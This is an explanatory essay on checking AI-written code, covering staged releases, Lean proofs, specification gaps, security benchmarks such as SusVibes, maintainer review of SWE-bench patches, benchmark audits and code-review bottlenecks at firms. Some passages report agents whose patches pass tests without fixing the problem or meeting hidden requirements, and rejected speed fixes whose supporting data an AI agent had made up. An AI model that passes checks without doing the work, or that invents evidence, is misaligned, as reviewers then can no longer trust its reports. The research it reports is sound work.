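Monitoring a release to a small share of customers works best for catching large effects. A version that always allowed refunds would raise the approval rate quickly. The version with "days ≤ 31" changes only what happens on day 31. If the shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month, 50 of them on day 31, a release to 1% of customers would produce one affected request every two months on average. Monitoring would almost certainly show nothing, and the shop would extend the faulty version to everyone.

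Staged release therefore works for catching faults that are frequent, visible and reversible. Unlike the other methods, it exposes paying customers to those faults.

### Proof, and the statement someone has to read

Unlike tests, a formal proof doesn't rely on a sample of inputs, but someone still has to read the specification. Specifications vary in length, and mathematics provides an extreme case. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is about 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

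Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Somebody has to read that line, because Lean would accept a valid proof of a different statement, but nobody has to read the rest of the code to trust the result. Anthropic also used a program to compare the line with the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, and ran a second, independent proof checker.

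The checker itself is nearly faultless, but some ways of using it are riskier than others. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes how it got Lean to accept a nonsensical few-line "proof" of the theorem. For one extreme input, Lean's mathematical definition of a text-slicing function gave an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole text, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

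The trick works only if the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its small core checker. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, including trust in the compiler. The long proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so this flaw doesn't affect it. Lean's developers have since fixed the flaw.

Agents have also become much better at proving properties of software. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested how well eight coding agents could prove that 159 Rust programs, translated into Lean, each met a specification written by a person. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73.0%, including half of the larger programs. GPT-6 Sol came second with 18.9%, and the older Opus 4.5 managed 3.8%.

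These specifications average 87 lines, for programs that average 171, whereas Fermat's theorem fits on one line. Reading the specification instead of the code saves some effort, but far less than reading the theorem instead of its proof, and the reader has to know formal logic.

The proofs also assume idealized arithmetic. The translation replaces the computer's rounded decimals with exact numbers and, in many programs, its limited integers with unlimited ones. A proof that a shop's partial refunds add up exactly to the purchase price could be valid in this model even though the real program is a cent off.

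Writing the code and the proof together for a whole code base is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this task using 43 code bases with 2,705 specifications, allowing 90 minutes for each code base. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 code bases. In a few cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct, which the rules allowed because the specifications didn't require speed.

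The same omission appears in contest problems, which do have time and memory limits. The agent system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified programs for 56.4% of a set of such problems, compared with 11.6% when GPT-5.5 generated them directly. When the researchers ran the verified programs on the contest's original tests, the programs still had trouble meeting the resource limits.

### The specification gap

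A proof can be valid but useless if the specification is too weak. For the refund function, someone might write, "If the function allows a refund, then days ≤ 30." A function that refuses every customer satisfies this specification. The specification also has to require that the function allow a refund whenever days ≤ 30. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) uses the term "intent-specification gap" for the difference between what people want and what the formula states.

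Language models leave gaps like this when they write specifications. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to specify a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. Its specification allowed any result unless the input was a lowercase letter, and the verification tool accepted it. The tool also accepted an empty specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a model that had to require that two numbers share no factor greater than 1. The model required only that they were not both even, so it allowed 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

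Agents can help find some bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that no program could meet a specification, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But such proofs can't identify a specification that is easy to meet and describes the wrong behavior.

Ordinary test examples can catch many weak specifications. The weak refund specification does not imply that a customer gets a refund on day 10, so a verifier that has to derive this example from it will fail, which shows that the specification is missing something. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 programs, some programs passed verification against specifications that were too weak, and the test examples reliably exposed these specifications. So tests remain useful for checking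 the specification even where a proof has made them unnecessary for checking the code.

A well-known piece of verified software shows both the strength and the limits of proof. The Lean project (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to the Lean language, got the new version to pass the library's tests, and proved it correct. One main theorem says that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. Users care most about this property, but a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem.

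*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how an AI agent attacked the converted library with fuzzers. In more than 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in the proved code. They did find a 156-byte file that could crash the ZIP archive reader, about which nothing had been proved, and a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses and every such proof assumes is correct. The post compares this to a 2011 study of the C compiler CompCert, which found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimization steps.

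### Code that works but isn't secure

Suppose the agent, while looking into a complaint about refunds, adds a line that writes each customer's card number to a log file. Anyone who can read the log can steal the numbers. The function still makes the right decision on every day, so all five tests pass. Coverage stays at 100%, a fuzzer finds no crash, the old and new versions give the same result for every refund, and a proof about the function's decisions remains valid. A mutation tool could delete the new line and report that no test failed, but it would report the same for every harmless logging line.

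Once someone realizes that a refund function might log card numbers, a test is easy to write. It processes a refund with a made-up card number, then checks that the number does not appear in the log. But there is no complete list of things the function must not do, even though a team can write down most of what it should do.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how often agents leave security holes of this sort. They built a benchmark, SusVibes, from security flaws that people wrote and later fixed in real open-source projects. For each task, they removed the affected feature and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. They then ran the project's functional tests, which check that the feature works, and security tests based on those that came with the original fix.

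The current version of the benchmark has 186 tasks. The agent that did best on the functional tests, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working solutions for 57.0% of the tasks, but solutions that were both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions had the flaw. In an earlier version of the paper, with 200 tasks, the figures were 61% and 10.5%.

In one task, the agent had to rewrite the password check in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Its function returned the correct result for every password, but it returned immediately for accounts without a usable password. The secure version runs a dummy check for those accounts so that every response takes about the same time. Without that check, an attacker could find out which usernames exist by timing the responses. A test that compares only the function's results can't catch this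 flaw.

Endor Labs, a software security company, has since run newer agents on these tasks. The agents can use the functional tests while they work but can't see the security tests. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) found that by April 2026 functional scores were much better but security had improved little. In September, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported a large improvement in both.

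| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% | Compagna |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% | Compagna |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% | Haynes |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | Haynes |

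Of the 156 solutions by Fable 5.1 that passed every functional test, 67 were secure. One of the secure solutions was in the compiler for Vyper, a programming language. It copies an array's data before recording the array's length. Haynes notes that with those two lines swapped, every functional test still passes, but an attacker can write outside the array's memory.

The rows are not strictly comparable. Endor Labs now excludes some tasks it considers an unfair measure of secure coding, and it discounts solutions that an agent copied from the project's history. It also sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, although its early runs came close to the original paper's numbers.

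The benchmark also selects for difficult tasks. Every task involves a feature that a human programmer once got wrong, and Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the flawed human version passed the functional tests. The figures show that passing a feature's functional tests is weak evidence that the code meets a hidden security requirement. Because the tasks were selected this way, the figures don't mean that more than half of all working AI-written code is insecure.

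Warning the agent about security weaknesses helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which category of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they had the model identify the likely weaknesses itself, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Newer models may make better use of such warnings. The security tests check for the flaw that the original programmers left, so a solution that passes them may still contain a different one.

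## How often tests and experts disagree

Researchers can find out what a project's ordinary tests let through by running hidden security tests, or by having experienced programmers review the same changes and comparing their verdicts with the test results. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took the second approach with coding agents' patches (changes to existing code). In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers checked the tests themselves for mistakes. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Qi, Li and colleagues measured whether changes that people had already accepted delivered what was promised.

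Between them, these studies cover every combination of verdicts:

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | Qi and colleagues: 9 of 30 merged speed fixes brought no significant gain or slowed the program down | METR: agents' success rate was 24 points lower by the maintainers' verdicts than by the tests |
| Tests fail | METR: 1 of 27 tasks. OpenAI: 59% of 138 hard tasks had flaws, mostly tests that reject sound solutions | METR: the other 26 of the 27 tasks |

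### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

METR took its patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that AI developers have used widely since 2024. Each task is a problem that someone reported to one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's patch solves the problem and leaves everything else working.

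METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

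METR did not tell its maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch, so a preference for human-written code can't explain their verdicts unless they could recognize an agent's style. Many reviewers admit to treating human and AI code differently. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 80% of respondents said they would probably accept a person's added tests without further explanation once CI had passed, but only 62% said so of an AI's. For refactors, which reorganize code without changing its behavior, 146 respondents rated the AI's revision lower than the person's and 21 rated it higher.

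The maintainers might also have been unusually strict or inconsistent. To check, METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so an agent whose work was as good as the original programmers' would be expected to score 68%. METR corrects for this by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%.

The average test score was 34.9 points higher than the average acceptance rate before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. These figures imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 57% of the tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. The maintainers therefore turned down about 60% of the agents' test-passing patches, compared with 32% of the human ones.

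The correction is rough. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches and could easily be 13 points too high or too low, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published error margin doesn't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers err only by rejecting good patches. If they also accept some bad ones, the correction makes the agents look better than they are.

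Much of the inconsistency seems to concern finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, including many they sent back. METR therefore tried counting any patch above 80% as a success. The agents' scores were still only about half their test scores, so strictness about minor details does not account for the gap.

### What the maintainers objected to

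METR sorted the main reasons for rejection by seriousness. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

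If a patch passes the tests without fixing the problem, the tests have produced a false pass and the maintainer is right to reject it. Writing the missing test can confirm this. The tests and the maintainer can both be right about a patch that works but is badly written, because the tests only checked whether it worked. Neither the test results nor the maintainer's decision measures how much trouble the patch would have caused over the following years.

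METR does not conclude that agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. The agents had one attempt at each patch, whereas human contributors can usually revise theirs after a review. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. But the agents also benefited because METR removed their leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers also reviewed patches for old problems without CI, and may have recognized some of the human patches.

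METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, found an even wider gap on larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two big projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Its code passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke rules on formatting or data types. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one mergeable. Linters and type checkers could have caught the broken rules, and a coverage requirement could have caught some of the missing tests. A team could therefore close part of the gap without a human reviewer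 by adding automatic checks that the benchmark did not include.

### Newer models

Agents have improved a lot since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so METR's percentages probably do not describe current agents. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a commentary on METR's data, argues that merge rates had been flat for over a year, and notes that nobody had measured them as carefully for later models. Five models are too few to establish a trend. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

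*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a replication, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and decided in advance what a change must do to be mergeable. Tests check each solution's behavior, other programs check that it stays within the scope of the task, and a language model judges its style. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

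One task is to write a new function and send all of a program's warnings through it. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would reach the file. Sending the whole warning through the function was one of the maintainer's essential requirements, so the solution scored zero.

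In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best scores, 51.8% on all the tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the hardest 100, at 54.6%, according to *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* on the tracking site LLM Reference. The benchmark changed versions in between, so the two scores on the hardest 100 are not strictly comparable.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, suggests that quality requirements now lower the strongest models' scores only slightly. It reports a "quality penalty" on FrontierCode of 1.25 to 7.59 points for a group of models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. On the security benchmark SusVibes, the same models' pass rates were 38 to 44 points higher on functional tests than on security tests. For these models, insecure code looks like a bigger reason to distrust a test result than untidy code.

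That does not mean METR's gap has closed, because FrontierCode's requirements are fixed in advance, whereas a maintainer reading a patch can object to something nobody had foreseen. Models also have plenty of room to improve on other benchmarks. Snorkel AI (2026) scores agents on what it calls "tasteful" solutions. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded on 33 tasks, or 34.7%. All three succeeded on only 13 of the same tasks, but at least one succeeded on 55, so many of the failures were on tasks that another model could do well.

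### Sound patches that fail the tests

The opposite disagreement, in which the tests reject a patch that an expert would accept, was rare in METR's data. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. Because the sample is small, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%.

OpenAI had tried to remove such errors when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three working independently on each, and OpenAI kept 500. For its audit in February 2026, OpenAI selected 138 tasks from this set that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

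In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that a sound solution didn't need. One task is to change how a tool draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import `get_annotation`, a function from the original programmer's solution. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that draws the diagrams correctly but names the function differently fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, the original fix for one mathematical function dealt with three problem reports, but the task describes only one of them. The tests check all three, and agents often solved the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

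OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the 500. METR's result is compatible with this because a flawed test doesn't reject every sound patch, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be bad.

Models now pass nearly all of these tasks anyway. The testing company Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 passed about 97% and failed some 16, so it must have passed most of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered flawed. A capable model may sometimes guess a hidden requirement. It may also reproduce the original fix from its training data, since these projects are public and developers train models on public code. For example, one task's tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning on the task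 included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this option.

In these cases the experts were right to disagree with the tests. The audit did not cover whether the solutions that the tests unfairly rejected were well written or secure, so those questions would remain unanswered even with fairer tests.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. People had vetted this benchmark too, and according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, human experts rewrote unclear tasks instead of discarding them. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

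OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026, then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It described four main kinds of flaw, which the online shop's refund function can illustrate:

| Flaw | What it could look like in a refund task | Usual error |
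|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests call a function named `can_refund`, but the task doesn't give that name | False rejection |
| Underspecified task | The tests refuse refunds on gift cards, which the task doesn't mention | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | No test tries day 30 or day 31 | False pass |
| Misleading task | The task says 14 days, but the tests expect 30 | False rejection |

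An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their descriptions, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the code and the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

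The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the agents in only 4.1%. A likely reason is that overly strict tests are easier to spot, because a reasonable patch fails and the error message shows which function is missing. With a low-coverage test, everything passes, and the reviewer has to think of an incomplete solution that would also pass. The engineers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so both counts may be too low, especially for this flaw.

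OpenAI has an interest in the result, because its models' failures look better if the tests are at fault. The data company Datacurve also has an interest, because it makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, but it reached a similar conclusion with a different method. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the solutions. According to that model's judgments, the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

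A team's own tests may not reject sound changes this often. OpenAI explains that benchmark builders take tests a programmer wrote for one particular change and apply them to solutions the programmer never saw. The task descriptions also come from long discussions among people who could ask each other questions. In ordinary work, an agent can usually see the tests and the function names they use, and someone can correct an unfair test.

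### Speed fixes that people merged but nobody measured

Tests and experts can also agree and both be wrong. AI agents submit many pull requests intended to make a program faster. Ordinary tests don't check speed, because a slow program can still give the right answers. A reviewer cannot reliably judge speed by reading the code either, because it depends on the data, the computer and how the programming language runs the code.

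Qi and colleagues found 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in the AIDev collection of GitHub pull requests. From the merged fixes that changed a test, they chose 30 that they could rebuild and time. They ran the old and new versions of the code 12 times each on small, medium and large datasets. A fix passed if it made the code at least 5% faster on the large dataset, by a statistically significant margin, and achieved any performance figure given in its description.

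By this standard, 18 of the 30 fixes delivered the speedup they promised, three delivered a smaller one, six brought no significant gain of at least 5%, and three made the program slower. The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on both versions. For 14 fixes, the tests revealed a change in behavior that the description did not mention. In ten of those, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle and that had not made the old version fail.

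In a fix of a few lines to java-util, a Java library, the agent replaced a search through every key in a list with a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The new version was 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys but 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's own test. It also failed to find a key if the keys had been added in descending order, a fault the project later repaired. The pull request's own tests failed on the merged version, and the same happened with three of the other fixes.

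Of the 28 fixes whose tests ran on the old code, 17 had tests that also passed on that code, so those tests could not have shown whether the fixes worked. For example, a fix to the build tool Rsbuild came with a speed test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code did in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would have caught only a slowdown of more than 2,000 times.

In these cases the measurements are better evidence than the merge, but only for the data that the researchers chose. Neither the measurements nor the reviewers' approval shows whether the program's users would notice the difference. The researchers also warn that the nine failures out of 30 may overstate the usual rate, because they needed small fixes that they could run in isolation, and the gains from such fixes disappear easily.

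### A merge is a noisy verdict

The 30 merges also can't all be treated as considered decisions by experts. In the larger collection, people merged 306 fixes from agents they had run themselves. They merged 209 of these within an hour, nearly always without writing anything. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js took four minutes to merge a fix that was supposed to store data for reuse. The code checks for the stored data but never stores any, so it repeats the calculation every time.

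Rejections are hard to interpret as well. Qi and colleagues also ran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. The promised gain held up in six cases, partly in four, and not at all in 13. The maintainers may have been right to reject most of these, but 61% of all the rejections came with no reason, and only 3% of the discussions included a request for a measurement. Some good work was lost too, including a fix that cut memory allocations per operation from 218 to 27. The rejected fixes went through a simpler procedure, often with data that an AI agent had made up, so their results don't show whether maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones.

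A project's record of merging agents' pull requests predicted whether it would accept a speed fix better than anything the researchers measured about the fix itself. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of the speed fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Including a measurement in the description made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the agent and the project.

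In the crewAI project, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, put duplicate results into a language model's input. No one approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

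## When review is the slowest step, and when the checks are

The two-line crewAI fix takes about a minute to read, so the agent's version spent almost all of its eight days waiting. A team's gain from writing code faster depends on where its changes wait.

### Amdahl's law and the review queue

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process. Suppose the online shop's agents can write 30 changes a day, its CI machines can test 14, and its programmers can review 10. The shop can then merge at most 10 changes a day. Doubling the number of agents would not raise this limit, but reviewing two more changes a day would raise it to 12.

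Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one step when the steps follow one another. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose writing takes 40% of the time that a change needs, and an agent makes it ten times faster. Writing shrinks to 4% of the old total, the other 60% stays the same, and the whole process is 1/0.64, or 1.56, times as fast. If writing took no time at all, the figure would still be only 1.67.

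The 40% may be too high. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing at roughly 25–35% of the work of developing software. Review, debugging, meetings, documentation and working out the requirements take up the rest. A tenfold speedup of a step that takes 25% of the time makes the whole process only 1.29 times as fast. The law also assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but an agent can shorten them by helping with debugging or lengthen them by writing confusing code.

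Amdahl's law doesn't cover the time a change spends in a queue. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random moments, one reviewer reviews them one at a time, and the length of a review varies randomly around an average. If the reviewer can handle more changes a day than arrive, the mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(capacity − arrivals) days, where capacity and arrivals are both measured in changes per day.

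If a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive, each change spends an average of half a day waiting or under review. If agents raise arrivals by 23%, to 9.84 a day, the reviewer can still handle them all, but the average time rises to 1/(10 − 9.84), or 6.25 days. The average number of changes waiting or under review rises from 4 to about 62.

The increase is so steep because a reviewer can't save idle time for later. At 8 arrivals a day, the reviewer has room for two extra changes, so a backlog of five from a busy morning clears in two or three days. At 9.84 arrivals, the same backlog takes a month to clear, and other backlogs form in the meantime. Above 10 arrivals a day, the queue keeps growing.

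Real teams do better because people react to the queue. When programmers switch from writing to reviewing, they add review capacity and reduce the number of new changes. In the example, the capacity to review one more change a day would cut the mean time from 6.25 days to less than one. Teams can also share the queue among several reviewers or take the urgent changes first. Or they can read less carefully, which shortens the queue but lets more faulty changes through.

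### What happened at about 700 firms

The 23% in the example is an estimate from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a 2026 paper by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. They measured what happened to code, review and finished work after firms adopted AI tools. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the activity of engineering teams. The data combine GitHub activity, calendars, staff lists, the use of three AI coding tools, and records from Jira, where teams list tasks and mark them as resolved. With these records, the economists could follow work from the first lines of code to the finished task.

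Comparing firms with and without agents could mislead, because the keenest adopters may have been growing faster anyway. Chen and Stratton therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time at firms that adopted at different dates. For example, one firm might adopt agents in March and see its pull requests rise from 100 a week to 140 by the summer, while another firm that won't adopt until the winter goes from 100 to 110. The late adopter's rise of 10 is used to estimate how much the first firm would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect of adoption is 30 pull requests a week.

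The design works only if early and late adopters would have developed in similar ways without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends heavily on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and trial runs take, which should have little to do with its growth. That is plausible, but the estimates could still reflect anything else a firm changes when it adopts agents, such as its rules for review.

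The paper has several versions with different results. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the November 14 version. The table shows the estimated effects of coding agents in that version and the August version.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
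| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | more | +38.6% |

The versions differ most on finished work. In August, Chen and Stratton could not distinguish the rise in resolved issues from zero, and they ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The November estimate is just above that limit. It uses data from a different set of firms and from five more months, when agents were better. Either difference could explain the change. "Agents produced no measurable increase in finished work" was a fair summary in August but is too strong now.

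In both versions, finished work grew much less than code did. This does not seem to be because firms took on bigger tasks, with each resolved issue representing more work. For the August version, Chen and Stratton trained software to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. There is also no clear evidence that firms used the gain to cut staff. The August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, though the estimate for engineers is much less certain and allows a fall of up to 13.8%.

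AI assistants, the older tools that suggest code while a person types, had much smaller effects. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. In the November version, their effect on resolved issues was close to zero. Assistants therefore never gave reviewers much more work.

In the November version, agents increased the wait for a reviewer to start by 59.9% and the time the review itself took by 58.5%. These delays are large, but far smaller than the simple queueing model would predict. In that model, a 35.7% increase in arrivals would give the shop's reviewer almost 11 changes a day instead of 8. That is more than the reviewer can handle, so the queue would never stop growing.

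The firms avoided this by shifting labor from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. The shop would need about 21% more review capacity to hold the increase in delay to 56%. The real firms added more labor than that, which makes sense if each change also took more effort to review.

Firms can't easily buy more review capacity, since most reviewers need to know the code already. According to Woodruff, someone familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article on the August version, describes an extreme case. A junior engineer told the economists that only one senior engineer could approve changes to their project, and that this person got to the junior's work about once a week.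 The number of programmers elsewhere in the firm didn't affect how quickly that project's changes were approved.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. In the November version, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to more than four times today's level. Review would probably stop being the limit long before then, because someone would have to decide what all that software should do and customers would have to want it.

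### Is review really the cause?

Reviews could be slower because there is more code or because the code is worse, and Chen and Stratton's model includes both causes. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself grew by nearly the same percentage, whereas more code alone would have lengthened mainly the wait. Pipeline Mag reports that in the August version, requests for revisions per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat, which also suggests that the drafts were worse. However, a reviewer with a long queue may take longer to return to each change, so the longer reviews could still be partly due to volume.

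The right remedy depends on the cause of the delay. Adding reviewers shortens a queue caused by a high volume of changes. If changes keep coming back because the agent overlooked a project rule, it takes less work to have a program check the rule before anyone reads the code.

Stricter rules could also slow reviews. One of the 21 engineers whom the economists interviewed described outages caused by AI-written commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. Such a rule lengthens reviews even if the code doesn't get worse or increase in volume. Firms would tend to introduce it soon after adopting agents, so the delay would appear in the study as an effect of adoption. In a sense it is one, but the firm could remove it by relaxing the rule. One interview doesn't show how common such rules are.

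Review habits may have been changing everywhere, with or without agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories from the AIDev collection and 228 developers in repositories where no agents were active. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. This doesn't undermine Chen and Stratton's estimates, because their design removes trends that all firms share, but it suggests that their result may not apply to open-source projects, where reviews got faster over the period Awan studied.

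Some evidence from open source fits the idea of a queue. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the fate of pull requests from information visible when they open, such as their size, their description and the project's popularity. Their software predicted acceptance very well but time to merge only modestly well. They suggest that delays depend largely on who is available and how the project organizes its work. However, they did not measure what the code does, which could also explain why some changes take longer.

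Other economists have similarly found a larger increase in code than in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares developers who use AI tools with developers who don't. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At 0.25, if AI effort becomes ten times cheaper relative to human effort, a firm uses only about 1.8 times as much of it for each hour of human work. If AI and people start out equally important in the textbook formula with this elasticity, even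 unlimited AI effort raises output by only 26% unless people also do more.

The same study found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Faster review would have put more apps in the stores, but people would have had no more time to use them.

### The missing rise in bug reports

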